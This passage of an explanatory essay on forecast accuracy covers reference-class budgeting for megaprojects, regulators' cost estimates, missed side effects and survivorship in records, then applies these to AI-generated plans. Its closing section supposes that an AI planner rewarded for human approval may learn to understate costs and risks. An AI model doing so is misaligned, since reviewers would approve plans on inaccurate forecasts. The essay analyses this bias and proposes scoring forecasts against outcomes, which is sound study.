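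Some large projects use several of these figures. The funder uses the cautious one to decide whether the project is worth doing and the middle one to set the budget. The builders get a tighter target, so they don't treat the whole allowance as money to spend.

The median cost overrun can mislead when a few overruns are enormous. For hydroelectric dams, *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019) gives a median overrun of 32% and a mean of 96%. If a government adds 32% to each dam's budget, half the dams will stay within budget, but the programme as a whole will fall far short of the money it needs.

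Choosing the reference class also takes judgment, because a narrow class may contain too few projects and a broad one may include projects unlike the new one. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) pools waste stores with other nuclear projects after finding that the two groups' overruns followed a similar pattern up to about 300%.

Flyvbjerg and Bester cite favourable tests of the method by other researchers. The Oxford study provides one more small check. The 2026 Winter Games in Milan and Cortina were not in its reference class, and by 2024 their estimated cost had already risen by 78%. The usual allowance would have been far too small to cover that increase, but an allowance based on the median overrun at past Games would have been enough.

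Past results seem to help more when they are used to adjust a budget than when they are shared as general advice. Olympic organisers began sharing lessons between host cities in 2000, and cost overruns fell until 2008 but then rose again. However, if promoters know that the approver will automatically double their estimates, they can submit lower ones.

A reference class gives the likely size of an overrun but not its cause. The engineer can take the shop's ten migrations as a reason to allow more time, but they contain no information about the billing program unless someone recorded what went wrong.

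### Why regulators overestimate costs

Forecasts of what regulations will cost tend to err in the other direction. In the published version of their study, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), Harrington and colleagues compared forecasts with later estimates for 28 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and safety at work. Later comparisons, which Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, summarises, found a weaker tendency in the United States and a similar one in a small British sample:

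| Comparison | Cost forecast too high | About right | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, 28 rules | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| US Office of Management and Budget, 2005, 40 rules | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| British rules, 2006, 8 rules | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The two American samples overlap. Harrington and colleagues counted a forecast as accurate if it was within 25% of the later figure, and the British study used the same standard.

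Some rules cost less than expected because they achieved less. Suppose regulators expect a rule to remove 100 tons of pollution at $10 a ton, for a total of $1,000. If firms remove only 60 tons at that price, the total is $600. The forecast of total cost was too high even though the forecast of cost per ton was right, and the public got only 60% of the expected benefit. Spending under a 1976 American rule on coke ovens was far below the forecast mainly because many firms didn't fully comply.

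People also find cheaper ways to comply. When American officials set a limit for a toxic chemical in cattle, they expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Farmers protected their herds and had to destroy only three cows. Before the United States introduced tradable permits for sulphur dioxide, some industry estimates put the cost of cutting emissions as high as $1,500 a ton, but permits later sold for about $150.

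Harrington and colleagues also suggest that forecast errors depend on who checks the forecast. Firms protest loudly when a regulator underestimates what a rule will cost them, but few people complain about an overestimate. With public works, the agency and its contractors both want the project to grow, and neither wants attention drawn to rising costs. Errors therefore survive when no one involved has a reason to challenge them. An AI planner's forecast may likewise go unchallenged when the manager reviewing the plan wants the work done.

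Simpson doubts that the counts prove bias. If a rule has an 80% chance of costing $50 million and a 20% chance of costing $300 million, its expected cost is $100 million. A forecaster who gives that figure is right on average but too high four times out of five. The ratio of forecast to actual cost averages 1.67, which also looks like overestimation. Simpson's own test, on 18 rules, found no significant bias, though a sample that small could easily miss one. Simpson mainly objects that the forecasts are inaccurate, whether too high or too low.

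*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) covers 28 studies of 13 major rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and identifies where the agency's forecasts went wrong. Firms complied with 10 of the rules in substantially different ways than the agency had expected. For eight, the agency had misjudged what would happen without the rule, and for six it had given too little weight to new technology.

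A plan's predicted benefits can depend heavily on what forecasters assume would happen without it. For a rule on renewable fuel, the EPA assumed that by 2022 a gallon of petrol would cost almost twice as much as a gallon of ethanol, so switching to ethanol seemed to save a great deal of money, but the two prices stayed fairly close. The agency had used only one forecast of fuel prices, so readers couldn't see how much the predicted saving depended on it.

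### Side effects in the official record

Most of these comparisons concern effects that someone had planned to measure. Flyvbjerg's database covers construction costs and first-year use, and Välilä thinks it probably leaves out effects on third parties. Harrington and colleagues left out the indirect costs of regulations because they couldn't find figures for individual rules. In models of the whole American economy, the long-run costs to society are 30% to 50% higher than what firms spend on compliance, which suggests that the indirect costs are large.

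The case studies do include some missed effects. For three of five American rules on hazardous waste, the EPA left out the cost of handling items such as batteries and fluorescent lamps, partly because it was unsure whether the rules covered them. The rules did cover them, and a later exemption saved an estimated $200 million. Another rule was meant to make employers remove lead from workplace air. Many employers gave workers protective gear instead, and several years later the air still contained extremely high levels of lead. An evaluator who checked only whether workers were protected would have missed the lead still in the air.

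Forecasts of benefits are no more reliable than forecasts of costs. *Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation* presents 34 comparisons from nine case studies and finds a slight tendency to overestimate both. According to the Cato Institute's *Presume Much*, 10 of the 22 benefit forecasts were at least 25% too high, six were fairly accurate and six were too low.

Environmental impact statements are the nearest official equivalent to a list of side effects, because they predict a project's effects on its surroundings. Auditors such as Ralf Buckley, who checked Australian statements against later monitoring, have found that many predictions are too vague to test. For example, the 1996 plan to remove cats from Macquarie Island mentioned that rabbits might increase, which would have been correct whether they rose by 5% or 500%. Similarly, a forecast for the shop's migration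 that "no order will lack a customer after 30 days" can be proved wrong, unlike "dependent services may be affected".

### Plans that never went ahead

Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge that their data include only projects that were built. As with the shop's rejected migrations, nobody learns which of the refused projects had overly pessimistic forecasts. Overly optimistic forecasts stay in the record, which makes forecasters look more optimistic than they are. Abandoned projects can distort the record the other way, since some of the worst failures never reach a final cost.

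Researchers also tend to choose the plans that are easiest to study. Half of the 28 studies that Fraas and colleagues reviewed concern two programmes for power plants, which have to report detailed data. The OECD's *Retrospective evaluation of chemical regulations* observes that regulators and the firms they regulate have little incentive to examine a rule's effects once it is in force.

One remedy is to decide, before approving a plan, how to check its effects afterwards. A Federal Reserve note (2025) quotes advice from the White House's regulatory office that agencies should design rules with later evaluation in mind, including the data that evaluation will need. Fraas and colleagues likewise recommend choosing the outcomes and methods when a rule is adopted, because otherwise the data may not exist.

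### What carries over to AI-generated plans

Training can give an AI planner a bias similar to that of people competing for construction grants. If developers reward a model whenever people approve its plans, it may learn to understate costs and risks, even without any intent to deceive, because such plans win approval more often. A separate evaluator would be less likely to share this bias if developers scored its forecasts against what happened after approval.

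Slow feedback is a smaller problem for software. The Olympics have produced 23 usable cases in more than half a century, while a busy company could record a hundred migrations in a few months. Such records can also help AI forecasters. Past results improved Claude's forecasts of AI experiments far more than longer reasoning did. But a reference class built from one AI planner's work may not fit its successor, which could make fewer mistakes or different ones.

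Quick feedback also covers only what someone measures. The shop will know the same night how long the lock lasted, but it may not notice an order without a customer until billing crashes. The approver could require the plan to name an engineer to count such orders and a date for the count.
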